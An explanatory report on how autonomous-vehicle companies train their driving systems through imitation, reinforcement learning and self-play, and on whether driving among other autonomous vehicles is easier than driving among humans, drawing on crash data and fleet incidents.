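ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimise surprise. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability the driver gave it. Suppose a driver turning left is 99% sure that an oncoming car will stop. If the car keeps going, the surprise is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. For a driver who thought the chances were even, it would be only about 0.69. The theory also treats goals as expectations, so a driver who expects not to crash will choose actions that make a crash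 unlikely.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), the research behind ReD, simulated conflicts in which the car ahead brakes, an oncoming vehicle strays into the driver's lane, or another vehicle fails to yield at a junction. Its model reproduced a wide range of earlier findings about how people respond.

This is a sensible standard for emergencies, and Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so others can examine it. But Waymo's announcement gives no results comparing its cars with ReD. The model also covers only part of good driving, since a car could avoid every crash that ReD avoids and still hold up traffic by waiting indefinitely to turn left. Waymo says it could extend ReD to ordinary interactions between road users.

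### Tesla: imitation, with an RL stage

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake and change lanes on most roads, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission for approval in Europe, says that the neural network at the core of FSD learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans".

The amount of human driving in the training data is less clear. Tesla's release notes for version 12, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), say that one network trained on "millions of video clips" replaced over 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. A clip could last a few seconds or several minutes, so this figure can't be converted into hours. The 6.5 billion miles mentioned in the European submission are the distance owners have driven with FSD switched on, not the amount of training data.

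Tesla's notes for version 14.3 list an upgrade to the "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training, as Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reports. The August notes, in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), repeat the line. It confirms that Tesla uses RL but does not specify the reward or how much of the training is RL.

Tesla does testing and RL with a neural network that generates video for eight of the car's cameras at once, according to a summary of a talk by its head of AI. Engineers can use it to replay past failures or add a pedestrian or a car that cuts in. The summary, which circulated under the name of Sawyer Merritt, a popular Tesla commentator, is second-hand and does not explain how the simulated drivers decide what to do.

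OpenDriveLab, a research group, has described a similar process in its World Engine project. A model first learns from recordings of human driving. World Engine then finds scenes where the model fails and rebuilds them with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. It generates harder versions of those scenes and trains the model on them with RL.

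Tesla's submission also shows how following human habits can conflict with written rules. Tesla asks for permission to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match surrounding traffic. It examined 708 European driving samples in which FSD went over the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. Tesla presents this as appropriate driving, but a regulator could reasonably object that the other drivers were speeding too.

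Tesla also has safety measures outside the network. It monitors the driver's attention, and automatic emergency braking evidently remains in use while FSD is on, since Tesla counts how often it activates. The supervising driver is a further check, which makes it hard to compare FSD's training with Waymo's from their results on the road.

Tesla released version 15 of FSD in November 2026 and says it makes critical interventions 25 times rarer. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, notes that Tesla doesn't say how often they happened before or under what conditions. The software that interprets the camera images also learned from millions of internet videos, which could help it recognise objects but are not necessarily examples of good driving.

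### Wayve: from trial and error to end-to-end learning

Wayve's first car learned to follow a lane by pure RL, but the company soon collected driving data too. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* says that employees recorded less than 40 hours of driving around Cambridge, after which the model could drive around the block.

Wayve now uses end-to-end learning instead of a hand-engineered system, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), adds that Wayve has tested its system in hundreds of cities without first mapping the roads or writing code for local quirks. The report does not give the amount of training data or mention RL, so the role of either in the current system is hard to judge. It also does not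 explain how the system learns local quirks, which might require recordings from each city or might come from experience elsewhere.

Wayve's simulated scenes come partly from GAIA-2, a model that generates driving video. Jamie Shotton, Wayve's chief scientist, says in Autonomous Vehicle International that the aim is to create harder tests and training environments rather than just replicate past driving.

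Wayve and Waymo disagree about hand-written rules. Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of the unfolding situation and identifies safe paths through it. Its engineers argue that programmed safety logic becomes unreliable in rare situations because nobody can write rules for all of them. Waymo told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale", and it keeps rule-based code and maps. Engineers can read why a hand-written rule rejected a path, but Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, says it is difficult to see how Wayve's system makes decisions. Nissan plans to sell a van with the system by March 2028.

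### NVIDIA: two driving systems in one car

NVIDIA has disclosed more about its training data than most. Alpamayo-R1 learned from 80,000 hours of driving before its RL stage, and KE:SAI believes that NVIDIA selected those hours from more than a million. If so, NVIDIA discarded over nine-tenths of the driving, so the choice of what to imitate matters a great deal. KE:SAI notes that neither the data nor the full training recipe is public.

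The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's software on public roads. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the car, an end-to-end AI system does most of the driving, while a "classical" safety system runs in parallel as a guardrail.

It is less clear whether the RL-trained model itself runs in the car. NVIDIA says on its product page that Alpamayo runs in the end-to-end part of its driving software. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes Alpamayo as a teacher for smaller production models and says it does not run directly in vehicles. The two accounts may refer to different versions, since the first Alpamayo has 10 billion parameters and NVIDIA later made a smaller one for on-board computers. Either way, the research on Alpamayo doesn't establish how much RL went into the CLA.

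NVIDIA is moving from simulators that reconstruct recorded streets to ones that generate new streets. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) explains that simulators built from recordings struggle with scenes that differ much from the original. The model it presents generates camera images in response to the car's actions, so the car can be tested in situations that nobody filmed. This solves the problem of how scenes look, but the simulator still needs a realistic model of how other drivers make decisions.

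### PlusAI: self-play as a source of traffic

Training for PlusAI's planner, SuperDrive, starts with more than 7 million miles of expert human driving on several continents. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* argues that human data alone tends to reproduce human driving, and the company wants its trucks to be safer than human drivers. It therefore uses self-play to create traffic for SuperDrive to practise in.

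PlusAI extended earlier self-play research to heavy trucks and highways, where a driver may have to prepare for an exit long before reaching it. Once the simulated traffic looks natural, engineers make it harder to drive in. They might, for example, make 60% of the simulated drivers change lanes at the same time.

PlusAI says it can simulate "millions of driving miles" in an hour on one GPU, which is plausible. Gigaflow covered about 520,000 miles per GPU-hour at an average speed of 19 km/h, so similar software would cover about 2.6 million miles with traffic moving five times as fast. At that rate, three hours of simulation on one GPU would cover more miles than all of PlusAI's human driving data.

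The account is less clear about whether SuperDrive learns from this traffic by imitation, RL or both. In one passage, self-play supplies "best-practice training examples", which suggests imitation of simulated drivers. In another, SuperDrive updates its own policy according to what worked, which suggests RL.

PlusAI also says that courtesy emerges without anyone programming it, because drivers who yield and wait for clearer gaps stay safer. In the Tartu experiments, however, the policy learned to avoid copies of itself without learning who had priority, which is a reason for caution. PlusAI warns that lawful but unnatural driving can confuse people and cause crashes. Its human data could keep the trucks' driving familiar to other road users, but it has published no test of this.

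Before the truck moves, a safety layer called Guardrails screens several candidate paths with collision checks and other fixed constraints. The company advertises SuperDrive's safety as "now moving beyond human capability", but gives no crash or intervention figures to support this.

### Has any car on public roads learned without human demonstrations?

Xiaomi's test vehicles, which run DriveRL in city traffic, are the clearest example of cars on public roads whose planner did not learn by copying human drivers, although its training scenes came from human driving logs. Wayve's 2018 car also learned without demonstrations, but only on a private road.

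Neither case is a commercial service. None of the other five companies describes a current vehicle trained without human driving data, though Wayve's public statements are the least conclusive. A developer might use a policy trained this way without announcing it, since release notes like Tesla's can cover a whole stage of training in one line.

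## Is driving among autonomous vehicles easier than driving among humans?

Autonomous vehicles on public roads today drive mostly among human drivers. As their numbers grow, they will meet one another more often, and many of their supporters expect this to make driving safer and easier.

### The claim and its three cases

In *Driving in the Networked Age*, the investor Reid Hoffman points out that AVs judge distances accurately at high speed, brake sooner than people and steer more precisely. They also don't drink, text or fall asleep. He argues that if thousands of people drove at 90 mph with little space between their cars, there would be far more crashes than there are now.

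Autonomous vehicles could keep smaller gaps because they react faster than human drivers. At 90 mph, a car covers 40 metres a second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 60 metres before braking. A car whose computer reacts in 0.2 seconds travels 8 metres. If the car ahead brakes and both cars slow down equally hard, the distance travelled before braking is the smallest safe gap. *A Future Without Human Driving* (2020), a law-review article, calls human driving bad policy.

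Besides reacting quickly, AVs can be built to follow rules that their engineers know in full, whereas human drivers make mistakes and break traffic rules. AVs can also send one another their planned moves. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes this as more accurate than having each car predict what the others will do. If every car ran the same policy, that policy would already determine which of two cars goes first when they meet at a narrow gap between parked vehicles.

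These advantages don't all apply to every pair of AVs, so the claim needs splitting into three cases.

| The other car | What an AV can rely on | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same policy | Shared conventions | The other car's destination, and what its sensors have missed |
| Runs a rival company's policy | Fast reactions, and usually obedience to traffic law | The other car's conventions, destination and level of caution |
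| Announces its plans by radio | The announced plan | Whether the plan will change, and what everyone without a radio will do |

Encounters between two AVs running the same policy will stay uncommon for some time. If AVs make up 20% of traffic and vehicles meet at random, both vehicles are AVs in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of encounters. If two companies each own half of those AVs, both vehicles share a policy in only 2% of encounters. With the same split, that share rises to 32% when AVs make up 80% of traffic. But robotaxis gather in the same busy districts, so on some streets they already meet often.

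### Why people are hard to drive among

After the Urban Challenge of 2007, a race for driverless cars organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, it was easy to overlook how hard it is to read other drivers' intentions. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) notes that the only people on the course were professional drivers in 30 other cars. There were no ordinary drivers, pedestrians or cyclists, who have to settle among themselves who goes first. The race's success nevertheless led many to call autonomous driving a solved problem.

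People also respond to the AV, so it is a mistake to predict their movements first and then plan around them. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied robots that plan this way in crowds. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops. They called this the freezing robot problem.

The obvious culprit is uncertainty. The further ahead a robot predicts, the larger the area where each person might be, until those areas cover all the available space. But slides by Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, explain why better prediction does not solve the problem. However good the planner, its expected cost can't be lower than this:

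E[minimum of J(robot's path), given everyone's future movements]

J is the cost of a path, which is high if the path is long or comes too close to someone. The minimum is the lowest cost the robot could achieve if it knew exactly where everyone would walk, and E averages over the possible futures. In a dense crowd, people walk so close together that even this minimum is high. Human pedestrians get through because others move aside for them, but a prediction that ignores the robot doesn't include anyone moving aside for it.

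A car joining heavy traffic has the same problem. There may be no gap until a driver notices its turn signal and slows down, so an AV that waits for a gap in the predicted traffic may never move. The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone will give way. Trautman and Patel's slides call this overaggressive and potentially dangerous because it treats the crowd as something the robot controls.

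The remedy is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict all the paths together. The model starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. For every pair of them, at every moment, it then multiplies the probability of a combined future by this factor:

1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model discourages close contact. If α is 0.99 and 2h² is 1 metre, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same place, 0.64 at one metre apart and 0.95 at three metres. Futures in which two people nearly collide therefore become improbable, and the most likely futures are those in which both move aside a little. The robot finds the most likely combined future, takes its own next step in that future, and repeats the calculation.

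In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this idea in a university cafeteria. Over about three months, their robot completed 488 six-metre trips through lunchtime crowds. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely in 63% of its 126 trips, compared with 19% of 108 trips for the best cooperative planner. People who steered the robot by remote control did better than the autonomous planners at every crowd density. A safety operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

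Removing human drivers would not by itself stop AVs from freezing. Two AVs that each treat the other as an obstacle can freeze just as a robot does among people, and the Tartu policy got stuck facing one of CARLA's rule-based cars. Copies of a policy trained together have an advantage because each has learned how the other responds to it. AVs from rival companies would need to predict when the other will give way, much as they now need to with people.

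### People who take advantage of a careful car

If a car always yields, other people have a reason not to yield to it. *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, from UC Santa Cruz, describes research there by Adam Millard-Ball, who treats crossing the road as a game of chicken. A pedestrian who steps out saves time if the car stops and risks injury or death if it doesn't. Most human drivers would stop, but some are distracted or drunk and might not.

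The size of that risk decides who waits. Suppose crossing at once is worth 1 point to a pedestrian and being hit costs 100,000. Let p be the chance that the car fails to stop. Crossing pays when:

1 × (1 − p) > 100,000 × p

Crossing is worthwhile for the pedestrian when p, the chance that the car doesn't stop, is below about 1 in 100,000. Among human drivers, p may well be higher than that, so the pedestrian waits even when the law gives them priority. If an AV is certain to stop, p is zero and the pedestrian can always cross. These numbers are only illustrative, but the reasoning holds without them, because stepping out in front of a safer car is less risky.

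Millard-Ball writes that, for the AV's passengers, the trip would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He expects this disadvantage to slow the adoption of AVs in cities. Planners could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or they could accept slower traffic and redesign streets around pedestrians.

The argument holds only if the car has enough room to brake, as Millard-Ball acknowledges in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars are autonomous, according to a summary of his work in The Drive. As long as AVs share the road with similar-looking human-driven cars, people may still wait to be sure that a car has seen them. But a robotaxi with conspicuous sensors on its roof is easy to recognise.

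*Artificial Intelligence in Traffic Systems* (2024), a review, reports that human drivers also exploit the caution of autonomous vehicles and drive more aggressively when following them. In a mixed-traffic experiment in *Development and Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), many drivers put their own performance before cooperation, and some ignored lane restrictions to finish sooner. However, the experiment was a race, so it encouraged this behaviour more than an ordinary commute would.

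Removing human drivers would remove their impatience, but AVs could learn to be pushy too. If one company's cars always give way, a rival's policy trained in simulation with them may learn to cut in front of them. This is less likely when all the cars share a policy, because any advantage to one car disadvantages another running the same policy.

### Who hits whom

Crash records show how often AVs do the striking and how often human drivers do. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crash reports that companies had to file with US regulators between July 2021 and December 2024. Many described scratches that few ordinary drivers would report, so the researchers judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes, 159 met or might have met that standard. The AV was the striking vehicle in 22 of those 159 (14%) and probably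 the main contributor in 23.

They also compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, leaving out freeways. The rear-end figures below cover crashes between two vehicles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Car hits the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
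| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Side-on or at an angle | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher |

Some of these rates are based on very few crashes. Only three crashes involved cyclists, so Waymo's true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human one. The 40% reduction in being hit from behind could also be chance, since the margin of error just includes no difference. The evidence that Waymos rarely hit the car ahead is stronger, because even the highest rate within the margin of error is 63% below the human rate.

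Human drivers have the same rate in both rear-end rows because the researchers counted one striking and one struck vehicle in each crash. Other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 13 times, while Waymos hit the vehicle ahead only twice. In traffic made up entirely of Waymos, the striking and struck rates would have to match. If Waymos followed one another as safely as they follow human drivers, the rate at which each car is hit from behind would fall from 0.26 to about 0.04 per million miles. This is a good argument for the same-policy case, but it extrapolates from two crashes and assumes that Waymos would drive no differently around one another.

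Newer records show a similar imbalance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and 24 of those Waymos were stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12 crashes, someone hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving one. Waymo wrote the reports, so the other drivers' accounts are mostly missing, but a car waiting at a red light is unlikely to be at fault.

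Waymo's own mistakes nearly always came from excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it safely. A fifth did not touch the Waymo but hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

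These records mostly concern AVs among human drivers, so they are better evidence that AVs share the road safely with humans than of how AVs interact with each other. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes in 2023 between cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. Their proposals for better records include linking reports by crash rather than by company, because a single crash can involve several AVs. Companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, so no one can calculate a reliable rate of crashes between fleets.

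### Booking a place at the junction

Cars that exchange plans could avoid much of the guesswork. In 2004, the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed replacing traffic lights with a reservation system, which works like this:

1. An approaching car sends the junction's computer its expected arrival time and speed, its size and the turn it wants to make.
2. The computer divides the junction into a grid of small squares and simulates the car's path across them.
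3. If another car has already reserved one of those squares for the same moment, the computer refuses the request. Otherwise, it reserves the squares for the new car.
4. A car with a reservation crosses at the agreed time. A car without one slows down and asks again.

At a left turn, the turning car can then follow a schedule instead of guessing what the oncoming driver will do. It might cross a square of the intersection half a second after the oncoming car has left it, a gap that would frighten most human drivers.

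In Dresner and Stone's simulations, the reservation system performed two to three hundred times better than traffic lights on their measure of delay. The ratio is so large partly because cars with reservations hardly slow down. If a traffic light delays a car by 30 seconds, a system 300 times better delays it by 0.1 seconds. This saves the car just under 30 seconds, which is valuable but less dramatic than the ratio suggests.

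The result depends on every car having a radio and crossing the junction at its reserved time. Human drivers can't reserve a precise path through the junction's grid, so Dresner and Stone later added traffic lights for them to the reservation system. Mixed traffic loses some of the benefit because the junction has to keep space free for drivers whose timing it can't control. Rival companies would also have to agree on a common set of messages.

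Field tests have shown that a few controlled cars can improve human traffic. Stern and colleagues put about 20 human drivers on a circular track, where small variations in speed grew into waves of stopping and starting. When one controlled car held a steadier speed, the waves faded. *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout* (2023) reports that human-driven vehicles in a simulated roundabout also benefited when the researchers optimised the autonomous vehicles' movements. People who tried the simulator felt safer when 80% of the vehicles were autonomous than when 20% were.

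Both experiments concern mixed traffic. They suggest that AVs can make driving easier for the people around them, which is a separate question from whether driving is easier for AVs when the other cars are also AVs. Feeling safer in a simulator is also weak evidence of being safer on the road.

### When every car makes the same mistake

Vehicles that share a policy don't disagree about conventions, but they also lack the variety in behavior that helps traffic get past unusual obstacles. In November 2026, a driver filmed 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) reports that the van had apparently parked in the lane and that the Waymos would not cross a double solid line to pass it.

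Human drivers would probably have got moving because they don't all make the same choice. If each had an even chance of staying behind the van, the chance that all 23 would stay is 0.5²³, or about 1 in 8 million. Real drivers influence one another, so the true chance is higher, but one impatient driver is enough to show the rest a way round. Copies of a policy that receive nearly the same input tend to make the same decision, so the cars all stayed and blocked the lane, though they may well have been right to obey the line.

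Similar reports describe smaller groups of vehicles. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* describes a driver who waited behind two Waymos that did not move at a green light for 50 minutes. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that some idling Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours during holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026. These incidents come from a fleet that drives millions of miles a week and don't show how often such delays happen, but they do show that a fleet can cause serious delays without a collision.

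Faults in shared equipment can stop far more cars at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic across Wuhan. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu lists at least 100 stopped cars and says police reported no injuries. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, puts the number at 80 to 100 and reports several crashes in which drivers hit the stopped cars from behind. Some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

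凤凰网 attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers. Without it, each car followed a rule meant to minimise risk and stopped where it was. That rule is sensible for one car with a fault but dangerous when it stops a hundred cars on main roads at once. Baidu had not disclosed the detailed cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Police had made only a preliminary finding of a system failure, though a passenger recalled customer service blaming the network.

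FintecDaily compares the Wuhan incident with one in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights and Waymos stopped in place. It attributes the San Francisco stops to the same kind of minimum-risk rule. The comparison is brief and second-hand, so it is weaker evidence about the cause than a technical report from Waymo would be. In both incidents, though, an event outside the cars, either a lost connection or failed traffic lights, affected many of them at once.

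China has since drafted a national safety standard that addresses this weakness. 凤凰网 reports that AVs would have to handle an unstable connection or the loss of remote assistance with their on-board systems. A junction that depends on reservations also needs a safe way to keep traffic moving when its computer or radio fails.

### When rival fleets meet

In November 2026, a Tesla Cybercab in Austin ended up between two Waymos. According to a passenger's account in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026), one Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab while another came up behind it. The passenger's photographs show the cars boxed in.

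The standoff shows how little a shared policy helps when the car between two Waymos belongs to another company. The wrong-lane Waymo could clear the road by backing up, or the rear Waymo could back up so that the Cybercab could too. A human driver might have waved or got out to talk. Because the standoff began with a car in the wrong lane, it is not a clear case of two policies with incompatible conventions.

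Encounters between rival AVs will become more common. Alvarez reports that Tesla's robotaxi service had more than 1,000 vehicles registered in Texas by late October. But we can't tell from one incident whether rival AVs have more trouble with each other than with human drivers. The best evidence on separately trained policies still comes from games such as Diplomacy, where an agent did badly when it played among agents trained in another run of the same method.

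Most companies that sell cars to the public train their driving systems on human driving, and these shared human habits could help fleets coordinate even if they have never trained together. If two AVs from different companies meet at a side road and both expect main-road traffic to go first, the one on the side road will wait and the other will proceed. Pure self-play doesn't give separately trained fleets shared conventions unless the rewards or maps supply them. Human data could therefore remain useful even in a city with no human drivers.

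### Pedestrians, cyclists and police officers remain

Roads without human drivers would still have pedestrians and cyclists, who don't announce their plans by radio. A reservation system that leaves half a second between cars would have to give them time to cross. Pedestrians also do better in Millard-Ball's game of chicken when every car is sure to stop.

The evidence on AV safety around pedestrians and cyclists is fairly encouraging. Understanding AI reports Waymo's estimate that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. By September 2026, Waymo's estimate was 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles, with larger differences for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). The independent study by Teoh and colleagues included too few such crashes to confirm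 Waymo's estimates.

Autonomous vehicles also have to respond to people directing traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person was controlling traffic. In one incident, a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. California had already banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. A single software update can correct a fault in the whole fleet, which is impossible with human drivers, but every car has the fault until the update arrives.

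### What simulated traffic suggests

Researchers have directly compared the same policy in AV traffic and human traffic only in simulation. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, a policy trained by ordinary self-play had a lower collision rate among copies of itself than among replayed human drivers (1.0% compared with 2.7%), while the imitation model SMART had a higher collision rate among copies of itself (6.1% compared with 4.4%). Whether AV traffic is easier therefore depends on how the AVs learned to drive.

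The most likely reason is familiarity with the surrounding traffic. SMART never practised with copies of itself, whose small errors can compound as they react to one another. Policies trained against replayed humans also did better among replayed humans than among copies of themselves, so driving seems to be easier in familiar traffic, rather than in AV traffic as such.

But the comparison makes human traffic look somewhat harder than it is, because replayed drivers are "completely indifferent to your actions", in Waymo's words. Counting only at-fault collisions among replayed humans narrows the gap, but the self-play policies still did better among copies of themselves.

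In the test among copies, the policy also had to control pedestrians and cyclists. SMART's higher collision rate in that test may therefore partly reflect difficulty controlling such varied road users rather than difficulty driving among its own copies.

A low collision rate among copies is also an incomplete measure of how easy the driving is. The nine-second scenes are too short for a queue to build up behind a parked van. Even Gigaflow's average of 17.5 years between incidents includes only collisions and departures from the road, so 23 cars waiting behind a van would not lower it.
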